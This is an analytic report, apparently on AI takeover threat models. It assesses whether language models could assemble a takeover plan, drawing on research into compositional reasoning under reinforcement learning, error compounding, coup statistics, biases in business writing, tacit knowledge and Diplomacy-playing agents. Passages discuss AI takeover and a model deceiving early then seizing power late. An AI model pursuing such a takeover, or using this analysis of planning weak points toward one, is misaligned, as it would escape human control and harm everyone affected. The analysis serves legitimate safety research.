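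Checking every combination of facts would soon become impractical. A planner that knew 1,000 facts about the city would have about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three to consider, nearly all of them useless. A good planner needs some sense of which facts are likely to affect each other, including facts from fields that people seldom discuss together.

Of the experiments on linking facts, the chatbot study by Berglund and colleagues comes closest to testing whether models can use a training document whose connection to the prompt is not obvious. For example, a model might recognise that a question comes from a safety test it has read about, even though the prompt doesn't mention the test. In their experiment, however, the prompt asked how a named company's chatbot would respond, which strongly hinted at what to recall, and there were only seven chatbots to choose from. The models'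 partial success shows that they could use a fact the prompt left out, but it is weak evidence that they could pick out the relevant one from millions.

The hidden-city experiment has a similar limitation. Nobody told the models to work out where City 50337 was, but their extra training consisted entirely of distances and directions between places, whereas a planner's evidence would be scattered among documents about other things. OpenAI's geometry proof is a better example of a model finding relevant knowledge, because it used number fields without being told to, but it is only one success.

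Researchers could measure this ability by training a model on thousands of documents about an invented city, with the chlorine delivery and the railway closure described in separate documents. They would then ask one copy of the model whether a flood would interrupt water treatment, and ask another to write a relief plan. Suppose the model answered the direct question correctly 95 per cent of the time, but only 20 per cent of its plans dealt with the chlorine. Most of the difference would come from failing to notice the link while planning, since the model could make it when asked. Researchers could then add more irrelevant documents to measure how quickly the problem grows.

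Written checklists could solve part of the problem. A model could list everything the city needs, then work out where each item comes from and what might stop it arriving. Instead of having to spot one difficult connection, the model answers many ordinary questions, and it can work through thousands of them with little compute. Checklists work well for floods because people have learned from earlier disasters what to include.

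Checklists from military and business planning would cover some of what a takeover plan needs, such as supplies, money and communications. They would help less with problems that arise only because the planner is software or because nobody has pursued the goal before. A model might still find those problems by reasoning from general principles, but it could not learn from past failures what its checklist had left out.

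## Does learning the parts teach the whole?

A planner with a complete checklist still has to combine the answers into a plan. Cotra expects models to learn to do this from practice on ordinary work, and several groups have run small-scale tests of whether practice teaches it. Some trained models on separate skills and then gave them tasks that combined those skills. Others included combined tasks in the training.

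### Three shapes of task

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by Yu He and three colleagues, represents a task as a diagram called a dependency graph. Each node, or point, stands for one use of a skill. An arrow from one node to another means that the second needs the first's output.

The simplest graph is a chain that repeats one skill, as when a clerk adds one delivery after another to a running total of stock. Even here, a mistake in adding the third delivery makes every later total wrong. A chain of several skills is harder, because the planner has to turn the output of one skill into a usable input for the next, such as using a road map to work out how many lorries are needed. In the hardest graphs, one result feeds several later steps, and some steps need results from several earlier ones.

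Even a very short relief plan has this last shape:

| Step | Kind of work | Needs the results of |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the open roads | Map reading | – |
| 2. Count the people in each district | Record keeping | – |
| 3. Work out how many lorries can run | Logistics | 1 |
| 4. Decide which districts come first | Strategy | 1, 2 |
| 5. Agree quantities and prices with suppliers | Negotiation | 2, 3 |
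| 6. Write the delivery timetable | Logistics | 3, 4, 5 |

The lorry count and the order of districts both depend on the list of open roads, and the timetable depends on three earlier results. The planner therefore has to go back to results that may be many pages old, whereas in a chain of steps the latest result is enough. The planner also has to check that the results agree, since a timetable for 200 lorries is useless if the food order assumed 300. Whenever more than one step is ready, the planner has to choose which to do next.

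The framework doesn't allow arrows to run in a circle, but in real relief work a supplier's refusal might change which districts come first, and that might change what the city needs from the supplier. The framework also takes the graph as given, whereas an official has to work out what depends on what.

### Training on parts and training on wholes

The researchers tested the three shapes with data structures, the ways computer programs arrange stored information. The simplest is an ordered list. A typical exercise on one part gives the model the list 1, 2, 3 and tells it to insert a 4 at position 2. Programmers count positions from 0, so the answer is 1, 2, 4, 3. The composed task then has the model delete the item at position 0 and insert a 5 at position 1. A model that tracks the changes ends with 2, 5, 4, 3.

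Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters. One copy practised only single operations, and another practised only sequences of them. Both trained for the same number of RL steps and earned a reward only for a correct final answer. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30. The researchers repeated the test on chains of several skills with two models from other developers, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion.

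Training on single operations often improved the models' performance on single operations but helped little with sequences. Training on sequences improved both. The gap between the two kinds of training was smallest when a sequence repeated one operation. When sequences mixed insertions with deletions, the model trained on single operations did barely better than the original model, regardless of how many times a sequence switched between the two.

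For the branching shape, the model had to repeatedly split a list of numbers in half, summarise each piece, and combine the summaries until they covered the whole list. Every copy did the individual operations almost perfectly, but the copy that had practised only those operations soon got almost no whole problems right as the lists grew longer. The copy that had practised whole problems did much better, though its accuracy also fell sharply with length.

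The comparison somewhat favours training on sequences, because each sequence contains several operations and so gives more practice per problem. The extra practice can't explain the result for branching tasks, where the models had almost nothing left to learn about the individual operations.

Composed practice still helped when the trees and graphs in the test had different shapes. It helped much less when the same kind of problem was presented as a story about patients booking clinic appointments or spaceships travelling between planets. The skill may therefore not extend far to work like a relief official's, where problems don't come labelled as trees.

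A pilot study found a similar pattern in tool calling, a more practical task in which a model uses another program, for example to look up the weather. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on either 300 requests that needed one call each or 300 that needed several. Training on single calls carried over poorly to requests that needed several, while training on several worked for both. However, looking up the weather in three cities takes three calls that don't depend on each other, so the pilot is better evidence about doing several things in one answer than about passing results from step to step.

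### Why good parts can make a bad whole

The researchers give two reasons for the asymmetry. Errors compound over a long task, and whole tasks lead to situations that separate exercises rarely include. They combine the two in one inequality:

probability of failing the whole task ≤ *C* × *ε*

Here *ε* is the model's error rate on separate exercises. Each situation that can arise in the whole task has a ratio, which is the average number of times it occurs in a correct run divided by the proportion of exercises that include it. *C* is the largest of these ratios.

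For a task with 20 steps, *C* is at least 20, and it equals 20 only if the exercises present each situation exactly as often as the whole task does. A model with a 1 per cent error rate on such exercises would fail the whole task at most 20 per cent of the time. If the exercises presented one of the situations a tenth as often as the whole task does, *C* would rise to 200 and the limit on the failure rate would rise to 200 per cent, which guarantees nothing.

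The whole task can fail as often as the inequality allows. Suppose a model has to add the numbers 1 to 20 to a list in order, and it makes a mistake only when adding 20 to a list of the first 19. It gets 95 per cent of the separate exercises right but never completes the whole task.

Combining skills creates unfamiliar situations when one skill produces unusual inputs for another. A purchasing clerk who has practised on orders for fixed quantities may do badly when road closures change the quantity every few hours. Branching tasks also require choosing which step to take next. Single-step exercises don't involve that choice, so even perfect accuracy on them doesn't show how well a model makes it.

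Learning carries over more easily from whole tasks to their parts than from parts to wholes. If a wrong first step always ruins the whole task, a model that fails 10 per cent of whole tasks can get the first step wrong at most 10 per cent of the time. A model that succeeds at whole tasks must therefore have some competence at the parts, as long as the whole tasks begin with the kinds of situation that the separate exercises cover.

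### When reinforcement learning teaches combination

Other studies seem to disagree about whether RL can teach models to combine skills. Differences in whether the training included any combined tasks explain much of the disagreement.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that change strings of letters, for example by reversing or repeating them. Names such as func_16 gave no clue to what the functions did. The model then had to apply one function to the output of another. RL on single functions did not teach it to do this. When the RL problems included pairs of functions, the model learned to handle pairs it had never seen and also much deeper combinations. Replacing RL with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the combined problems did not have this effect.

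When the original model had many attempts at each problem, it caught up with the model trained with RL on single functions and partly caught up on pairs, but it stayed well behind on combinations of three or more. This is evidence against the sceptics' view that RL only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already have given. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a model pretrained only on known chains of symbol changes. After RL, it solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

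*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports more pessimistic results, but its models were trained only on separate skills. In one case, a model with seven billion parameters practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, finding the roots of polynomials. The researchers then tested it on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Reinforcement learning greatly improved many of the separate skills, and scores on problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points. It did not improve scores on the combination of divisors and polynomials, and most other combinations gained little. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, but those gains shrank or disappeared when the researchers replaced one or both skills with similar ones.

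Sun and colleagues also set a harder test, which required a model to merge two skills into a single method. They excluded problems that the model could solve by using one skill and then the other, whereas Yuan and colleagues' functions always run one after another. A relief plan needs both kinds of combination. A planner can survey the roads and then work out how many lorries are needed, but finding a good bargaining position requires thinking about supplies and the supplier's motives at the same time.

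In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested training on combined tasks, using ordinary mathematics problems. One of their source problems asks for the sum of the solutions of |2*n* − 7| = 3, which is 7. The combined version calls this sum *X*, defines *Y* as 6 less than *X*, and puts *Y* in place of a number in a second problem. After training on pairs like this, a model with four billion parameters solved 69 per cent of chains of three problems. A copy trained on the single problems solved 40 per cent. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the figures were 80 and 70 per cent. Single problems may have worked better here than in the experiments on data structures because most mathematics problems already require several steps.

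The link between the problems mattered more than the extra length. The smallest model averaged 28.1 per cent across six standard tests after training on single problems, 24.8 per cent when Xu and colleagues put two unlinked problems in each prompt, and 30.3 per cent when the two were linked. The reward depended only on the final answer, but fewer than one attempt in 200 reached the right answer from a wrong intermediate value. Rewarding only the final answer can therefore teach the earlier steps, at least where the right answer is hard to reach by luck.

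### A first success to build on

One result still conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' account. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used RL to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on chains of three to five arithmetic problems written in invented digits. RL helped a great deal if the model's earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but produced no improvement if it had included only separate problems, even though the model had each of the skills it needed. They conclude that RL can extend an ability to combine skills but does not create one.

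The results may differ because of how often the model succeeded at the start. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of at least three. Both groups used a type of RL that compares several attempts at the same problem, so if every attempt fails, there is no successful one to favour. With eight attempts and a 10 per cent chance of success on each, the model gets at least one right on 57 per cent of problems. With a 0.1 per cent chance, it gets at least one right on fewer than 1 per cent.

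Yuan and colleagues' model may also have benefited more from pretraining. Its test problems looked like ordinary computer code, in which one function often takes the output of another, so its pretraining data probably included many similar examples. That data is unlikely to have included anything like chained arithmetic in invented digits.

Xu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Training directly on chains of three problems gave an average of 29.8 per cent, no better than the 30.3 per cent from training on pairs. A model trained on single problems, then pairs, then chains of three reached 36.4 per cent, though it also trained for longer. Together, these studies suggest that RL can greatly strengthen a weak ability to combine skills if the early tasks are easy enough for the model to succeed sometimes.

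This means a company could teach a model to plan by starting with short plans and gradually lengthening them, without having to train it on tasks as long as a takeover. But each stage needs reliable feedback, which is scarce for plans that depend on other people.

### Some shapes stay hard

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, distinguished longer tasks from tasks with a new structure. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Unlike in the functions and chained problems, the model isn't told which operation comes next, so it has to find the structure of the solution.

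Qwen models trained with RL on puzzles with three or four numbers solved 68 to 75 per cent of five-number puzzles and 41 to 45 per cent of six-number puzzles when given 32 attempts at each. In another experiment, the training set excluded every puzzle whose solution had the form *A*/*B* + *C*, along with all the four-number puzzles built on it. The model still learned to produce solutions of these forms. This is good evidence that RL can teach a model to build structures it has not practised.

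However, some structures remained difficult. The way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). Someone writing this from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 before working out that the divisor is one third. Park and colleagues call such solutions right-heavy, because most of the work comes after the main operation. The smallest model's answers were correct 61 per cent of the time when they were right-heavy with division as the main operation, 77 per cent when most of the work came first, and 88 per cent when the work was evenly split.

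Relief planning also has such decisions. Hiring an airfield makes sense only if the aircraft, the fuel and the onward transport all work out, and the coordinator may have to sign the contract before knowing whether they will. But larger models had less difficulty. For the largest, with seven billion parameters, the three figures were 80, 83 and 91 per cent. When subtraction was the main operation, it did slightly better on right-heavy solutions than on those with most of the work at the start.

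### Learning which skill to use

These experiments also provide evidence about how models choose skills, not just how they combine them. Before RL, Park and colleagues' model could already write solutions in the forms they later removed from training, but it hardly ever used them for the right puzzles because it lacked a sense of when they applied.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied the same ability directly. Some of their problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. Before RL, a model that had learned both methods picked between them at random and solved 47 per cent of the harder problems. After RL it solved 96 per cent, mainly because it had learned which method suited which problem. A model that had learned only to work forwards solved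 about 11 per cent of the problems suited to working backwards, both before and after RL.

RL therefore taught the model to choose between methods it already had, but did not teach it the missing one. Sun and colleagues similarly found that accuracy usually stayed near zero when test problems called for an approach unlike anything in the practice problems. On one type of matrix problem, practice with a familiar method lowered the score from about 70 to 40 per cent on problems that needed a different method.

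A model that has read widely in strategy and negotiation has far more than two methods to choose from, which supports the case that general knowledge is enough. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model learned from reward which method to use on the same two kinds of problem that appeared in the test. A model planning for a new goal would have to judge which familiar problems that goal resembled. It might choose badly, as Sun and colleagues' model did, because a method that had worked well in practice looked right.

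### How small errors add up

A long plan needs highly reliable steps, whatever its structure. If a plan has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the plan, it succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Raising the success rate to 99.9 per cent per step would be hard to notice on a single step, but it more than doubles the plan's chance of success, to about 90 per cent.

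A planner can get the same improvement by checking its work, even if the model itself gets no better at the individual steps. If it makes a mistake on one step in 100 but catches and fixes nine out of ten, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the chance of success again rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

Checking can also introduce errors, which this estimate ignores. Sun and colleagues examined wrong answers from the reasoning models of early 2025 and found that in about 38 per cent of them, even on the easiest problems, the model had first reached the right answer and then changed it. If the planner that catches nine mistakes in ten also spoils one correct step in 200, its chance of completing 100 steps falls from 90 to about 55 per cent. That is still better than not checking, but most of the benefit is lost.

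The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. A model with a mistaken belief about the roads may repeat the error in the lorry count, the food order and the timetable. For a given average error rate, more plans will be free of error if mistakes cluster in this way. But clustered mistakes are harder for the model to catch, because the belief that caused them also makes them look correct.

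On the other hand, few real plans fail because of one mistake. Unlike a data-structure problem, which has a single right answer, a plan to supply a city can still work if one lorry is late. If a district has two independent supply routes and each works 90 per cent of the time, at least one works 99 per cent of the time. Good planners therefore pay for spare capacity. The steps that matter most are those with no substitute, like the chlorine delivery in the flood. A takeover attempt might have more such steps because it would meet resistance.

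### From small models to frontier agents

The models in most of these experiments had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and were trained on a narrow set of problems. The leading companies train much larger models on a wide range of whole tasks, and pretraining text contains many complete cases. We can therefore infer fairly little about these larger models from the failure of training on parts alone. It matters more whether training on some whole tasks improves performance on others.

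Companies can't avoid this question by training on every task, because the number of possible composed tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps, as *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points out. Some evidence suggests that practice at combining skills carries over between subjects. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained to combine string functions also became better at Countdown, as long as it had already learned the basic skills that Countdown requires. It clearly outperformed a model that had learned the basic skills for both tasks but had never practised combining them. Xu and colleagues linked physics problems to mathematics problems and also found improvements in law, engineering and chemistry, but the gains outside mathematics were small and the tests were exam questions with known answers. The weak results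 on clinic appointments and spaceships suggest that a small model can fail to recognise a familiar structure even when only the setting changes.

*SkillNet* presents a library of more than 500,000 skill packages and tests whether agents built on larger models can use them. In simulated housework, shopping and laboratory experiments, agents with suitable packages earned about 40 per cent more reward than agents without them. The researchers had made those packages from records of experts doing the same kinds of task, so the result is stronger evidence that good instructions help than that agents can pursue new goals.

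A second test was closer to planning. It used 159 tasks built from chains, branches, merges and "diamonds", in which work splits and then rejoins. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to pick the right packages from a pool of more than 2,000 and work out which ones depended on which. On average, they found the complete set of packages for only 19 per cent of tasks and the complete workflow for 18 per cent, even though no task needed more than five packages.

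The scoring was strict, however, because a single missing package counted as failure, and so, presumably, did a different workflow that would have worked. The models found about 45 per cent of the individual packages they needed. Part of the problem was finding the packages. A dedicated search program recovered the complete set for 59 per cent of tasks when it could return ten candidates. On a separate benchmark, GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 46 per cent without packages and 67 per cent with a system that selected them. Engineers can therefore make up for some of a model's weakness at choosing skills by building better tools.

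Like checklists, such tools depend on someone having written the right instructions. The packages raised success by 50 percentage points in geospatial analysis, where the work follows regular procedures, but lowered it by about 6 points in academic research, which requires more open-ended exploration. They hardly helped with tasks that needed one skill, and helped most when several results fed into one step. On diamond-shaped tasks, they helped strong models considerably but sometimes made weaker models worse.

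Task length offers another way to compare frontier agents with the small models. Researchers often describe an agent by the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. If uncorrected mistakes occur at a constant rate, an agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would complete 80 per cent of tasks lasting about two and a half hours, and 99 per cent of tasks lasting about seven minutes. To double the length of task it completes half the time, the agent would have to halve its rate of uncorrected mistakes.

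On this measure, the sharp decline small models showed on problems of length 30 is not a fixed limit. If eight hours of expert programming takes 1,000 steps that all have to be right, an agent that succeeds half the time leaves only about one uncorrected mistake in 1,400 steps. Much of that reliability probably comes from repairing mistakes rather than avoiding them. Software makes repair easy, because a program that doesn't run usually produces an error message within seconds. But a negotiator who has misjudged a supplier may not find out until the goods are due and the supplier doesn't have them.

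## What business, military and political writing can teach

The argument that general knowledge is enough assumes that human text contains the parts of a takeover plan. The argument that models will learn to deceive early and take over late relies, by contrast, on the impression that text contains very little about seizing power. Very little has been written about seizing the whole world, but political scientists have catalogued hundreds of attempts to seize the government of a single country. It is less clear how much a person or a model can learn about strategy from reading about these attempts, or from business books and generals' memoirs.

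### Hundreds of coups, but no takeover

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove a country's chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. By that rule, the Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists, then removed duplicates and events that turned out to be protests, rebel offensives or rumours. This left 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded.

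The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) puts the total since 1950 at more than 490. Powell provisionally added an attempt in Niger on the day it happened, 29 August 2026, and expects to revise the data substantially. Other researchers use different definitions and starting dates and get higher totals. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois also lists 281 conspiracies, which the table leaves out. allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem* uses a separate database.

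| Source | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| allAfrica | 1946–2025 | 601 | 299 | 50% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

Scholars have also tried to explain the outcomes of coups. Powell and Thyne's sources include Samuel Finer's book on the military in politics, Rosemary O'Kane's book on what makes coups likely, and an article on the lessons of failed attempts. A large library of training text probably includes much of this work.

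*coups and regimes*, a statistical study of how the type of government affects coups, starts from the hypothesis that people attempt a coup when they expect it to work. If that is right, the success rate of about half is as high as it is partly because plotters with poor chances never try. The rate would then be a poor guide to the prospects of an attempt made regardless of the odds.

Holding power for a week is also different from gaining permanent control. The military regime that seized power in Niger in 2023 had to fight some of its own soldiers in the capital three years later, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations notes that coups tend to lead to more coups. None of the databases contains a lasting takeover of the whole world.

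Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts includes no seizure by software. Their definition requires the perpetrators to come from inside the state, so every attempt on the list involved people who already held a command or an office. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups might misuse AI, notes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. It adds that established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Past seizures therefore depended on what people were willing to do and what they expected others to do. An AI system that needed human cooperation would face some of the same difficulties, but without the rank, shared service or personal ties that past plotters had.

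### Books about winners

Business writing offers far more advice on strategy, much of it unreliable. Rosenzweig's *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (2007) summarizes the argument of his book *The Halo Effect*. The halo effect is the tendency to judge particular qualities from a general impression. People credit a highly profitable company with a clever strategy, a visionary leader and a strong culture, then call the same strategy foolish and the same leader arrogant when profits fall, even if little else has changed.

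In February 2005, *Fortune* ranked Dell as the world's most admired company. Two years later, after its results slumped, commentators blamed complacency and reluctance to change. Rosenzweig points out that Dell had been expanding into printers, storage and televisions, where its skill at manufacturing might have helped. Critics could also have called Dell complacent if it had stuck to computers, or hubristic if it had gone into consulting.

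The effect also appears in experiments. The researcher Barry Staw told some people that their group had performed well and others that theirs had performed badly, although the groups had done about equally well. Those who heard good news remembered more cohesion, better communication and more openness to change.

Survivorship bias makes matters worse. Suppose 1,000 companies take a bold gamble that turns 10 per cent into giants and bankrupts the rest, while 1,000 cautious companies each have a 2 per cent chance of becoming giants and otherwise survive at a modest size. An author who studies the 120 giants will find that 100 of them were bold, and may well recommend boldness. The 900 bankrupt companies, which would have shown the danger, are not in the sample.

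The 1982 bestseller *In Search of Excellence* studied 43 excellent American companies without comparing them with others. Over the next five years, only a third of them grew faster than the stock market, and 30 of the 35 with available figures became less profitable. *Built to Last* (1994) improved on this by comparing 18 outstanding companies with 18 that were merely good, but its evidence came largely from press articles, company histories and other sources prone to the halo effect. More than half of the outstanding companies failed to match the market over the following five years. Some decline is normal, since a company chosen at its peak has probably had some luck. Rosenzweig thinks this decline was too fast and too widespread for the book to have found the real causes of success.

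Reading more books of this kind does not solve the problem. Rosenzweig distinguishes noise, which is random error that tends to cancel out in a large sample, from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. A vote among sources, like the one that helped the chess model, works only when the sources make different mistakes. Business writers who all know which companies prospered tend to make the same mistake, so a model that adopts their majority view will make it too.

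A language model that predicts text very well might learn that praise tends to follow results, because last year's profits help predict whether a journalist will call a chief executive visionary. Its training text probably also includes criticism like Rosenzweig's. The model could therefore learn to distrust success stories, but it would still have to find out what causes success.

Even sound advice loses value when rivals follow it. Kmart improved its purchasing and stock control during the 1990s, but Wal-Mart and Target improved faster, and Kmart declared bankruptcy in 2002. A takeover plan based on published strategy would have a similar weakness, because the people resisting it could read the same books and consult similar models.

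### What memoirs leave out

Political and military memoirists also write with hindsight, and they have reputations to protect and secrets to keep. Powell and Thyne did not judge coups by whether the leaders achieved their aims, because coup leaders nearly always say they are acting for democracy and freedom. They also left out plots that never led to open action, partly because governments sometimes invent or exaggerate plots to justify repression. Accounts from both plotters and governments can therefore mislead a reader about what happened and why.

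Secrecy can distort the history of even a heavily documented war. In the Second World War, Allied commanders often knew German plans because codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German messages. Britain kept this secret until the 1970s, so the many memoirs and histories published before then left it out. Their readers might have credited a general with insight when he had simply seen the enemy's orders. Historians have since corrected the record, and a model can learn from their work, but they can't correct accounts distorted by secrets that are still hidden.

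### When experience makes people good judges

Writing about strategy would be more useful if experienced strategists could be trusted to know what works. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, examined when to trust experts' intuitions. Kahneman, known for research on errors of judgment, and Klein, who studied the skill of people such as firefighters, agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that observable signs reliably indicate what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

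An experienced fire commander may sense that a building is about to collapse, because collapses probably have early signs and the commander has seen many fires. Stock traders have much less reason to trust their hunches, because a share's price should already reflect any public information that would predict it. Some feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who examined patients' tongues to check his hunches about who would develop typhoid. He was often right because he did not wash his hands and was infecting them.

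Logistics meets the two conditions best. A dispatcher finds out the same day whether a lorry arrived on time. Kahneman and Klein mention logistics specialists, along with engineers and weather forecasters, as people who typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. They suggest that people in such professions learn where their expertise ends from standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences. Writing by logistics specialists should therefore be fairly reliable.

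Negotiation only partly meets the conditions. A buyer who haggles every day soon learns which offers suppliers accept, but seldom learns what else they would have accepted. If a supplier agrees to a price of 100 but would have agreed to 80, the buyer considers the deal a success. People may therefore learn from experience how to close deals, but not how to get good ones. Peace negotiators have even less to learn from, because few people negotiate more than one or two treaties and the results may take decades to appear.

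Strategy is the least reliable of the three, though some of it can be learned. Kahneman and Klein describe warfare, like poker, as uncertain but regular, meaning that better moves reliably improve the chances of winning. They consider long-term political forecasting close to impossible, and cite research by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Commanders can learn from repeated small engagements, but planners have much less experience to draw on when a plan depends on how several governments will behave over ten years.

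Feedback is scarce partly because there are too few cases. Suppose one approach works 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. A researcher would need about 390 attempts of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Powell and Thyne found only 457 coup attempts of every kind in 61 years, under very different governments. By contrast, a large haulage company could load enough lorries in a week to compare two loading methods.

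A model might still judge strategy better than experts do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in medicine and psychology, that compared human judgments with formulas and other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods were better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and worse in eight. Their main advantage in irregular environments was consistency, since people tend to weigh the same evidence differently from one day to the next. But the methods were still often wrong, and building one requires similar past cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A takeover has no similar past cases, and the people resisting it would be trying to change the conditions.

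In a 2025 report, Forethought says it expects that sufficiently advanced AI could supply political strategy and strategic planning. It is referring to systems far more capable than those of 2025, and it says it is not clear how much of an advantage they would have over humans in these areas. One reason for doubt is that the writing on strategy an AI system would learn from includes a great deal of confident advice that nobody has properly tested.

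Some written advice helps even without a good record of past cases. In a premortem, which Klein developed, team members imagine that their plan has failed disastrously and spend two minutes writing down the reasons. People tend to find more faults when they assume that failure is certain. A model could do this for a relief plan and might notice the missing chlorine even if no earlier flood had interrupted the supply, but it would still miss any cause of failure it could not imagine.

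### Know-how that nobody writes down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot put into words. A relief coordinator may be able to tell from a mayor's voice over the phone that the shelters are not ready, but be unable to explain how. Kahneman and Klein note that skilled judges are often unaware of the cues that guide them, so even an honest and careful expert may leave the most useful knowledge out of a manual.

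In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied several British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced. None of the scientists he studied got one working from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and some who had such contacts still failed.

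One reason was that a particular wire had to be short, and at first even the successful builders did not know that its length mattered. A circuit diagram doesn't show wire lengths, so someone working from the diagram could easily make this wire too long. Visitors who copied the layout of a working laser got the length right without noticing.

This is a problem for the premise that the parts of a plan are already in the text. The laser builders had published papers to work from and strong scientific training, and they could see immediately whether their machine worked, but their documents still left out something essential. Writing about business strategy has similar gaps. Rosenzweig says that Lenovo became a stronger rival to Dell partly because it hired a former Dell manager, who brought some of Dell's skill at execution. Journalists had been praising Dell's methods for years, but reading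 about them was apparently no substitute for hiring someone who had used them. Rosenzweig made this judgment after the fact, though, so it deserves some of the caution he recommends.

But people can sometimes put tacit knowledge into words. Once physicists understood why the wire mattered, they could explain it in a sentence. Researchers have also interviewed neonatal intensive care nurses about which signs led them to suspect that a baby was ill, and turned the results into an instruction manual. How much remains unwritten probably varies among strategy, logistics and negotiation. Companies have long had reason to write down procedures for moving goods because they constantly train new staff, but they have less reason to publish how they bargain, since their suppliers would read it too.

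### Learning from records of practice

Models can also learn from text that was not written to teach, such as letters, court files, computer code and other records that people made while working. These records may reveal habits that the writers never thought to explain. For example, a series of letters between a buyer and a supplier shows how each side responded to the other's offers. A model trained to predict the supplier's next letter gets immediate feedback on its guess, even if the buyer waited weeks for the reply.

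Records made at the time also avoid much of the hindsight in memoirs and business books. A purchasing manager who writes to a supplier in March does not know whether the company will be bankrupt by December. Such letters can provide the evidence Rosenzweig wants, which does not depend on knowing how a company performed. They would be particularly useful to a model if they came from both successful and failed companies and were paired with what happened to each.

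Few collections meet that standard. Most companies keep their correspondence private, and what becomes public is often unusual. For example, the best-known public archive of company email comes from Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal, and court files mostly cover relationships that went wrong. People planning a coup have good reason to write down as little as possible. Models are therefore likely to learn more from these records about ordinary buying and selling than about contests for power.

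Reinforcement learning can get around gaps in the written record because it lets a model develop its own know-how. Training stores the skill in the network's parameters, so nobody has to put it into words. If a laser needs a short wire, a model that repeatedly builds and tests the laser in a realistic simulation can learn to keep the wire short without being told why. Developers can build a fairly accurate logistics simulation from maps, timetables and delivery records. For negotiation, they can have models bargain with people or with other models, though a model trained mainly against other models may learn to exploit weaknesses that people do not have.

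A simulation of long-term strategy is much harder to trust, because its designers have to decide what causes success. If they follow the business bestsellers and make a strong company culture raise profits, the model will learn to build one whether or not it helps real companies. More practice would only make the model better at winning under those assumptions. Trials in which real business owners act on a model's advice avoid this problem, but it can take months to find out whether the advice worked.

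## How models do when strategy, logistics and negotiation must work together

A flood coordinator bargaining with a water supplier must also track how many lorries are free and which districts can wait. Researchers have tested models on tasks that combine strategy, logistics and negotiation, from board games to running real shops. The results are more relevant to planning for a new goal if the models' training data contained little about similar tasks, if nobody told the models which skills to use, and if the people or programs they faced changed tactics in response.

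### Alliances on a board

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete to control Europe as it was before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write down their orders and reveal them all at once. Players need allies to get far, but they are also competing against those allies.

Meta's program CICERO reached human level at Diplomacy in 2022. This is weak evidence that a language model can combine strategy with negotiation, because engineers connected a fairly small language model to separate planning software and trained the system on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis which found that CICERO won mainly through better strategy, not better communication.

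Duffy and colleagues tested general-purpose models with no special training for the game. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. Models earned points for surviving, holding supply centres and winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with an average of 41.2 points, and the weakest model scored 29.4. Larger models generally did better. Between 6 and 14 per cent of orders broke the rules.

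The software did part of the work by listing every legal move and calculating the shortest routes to nearby targets. The combination of skills was also not new, because people have written about Diplomacy for decades. However, the researchers suspect that the models' training data included little about its tactics.

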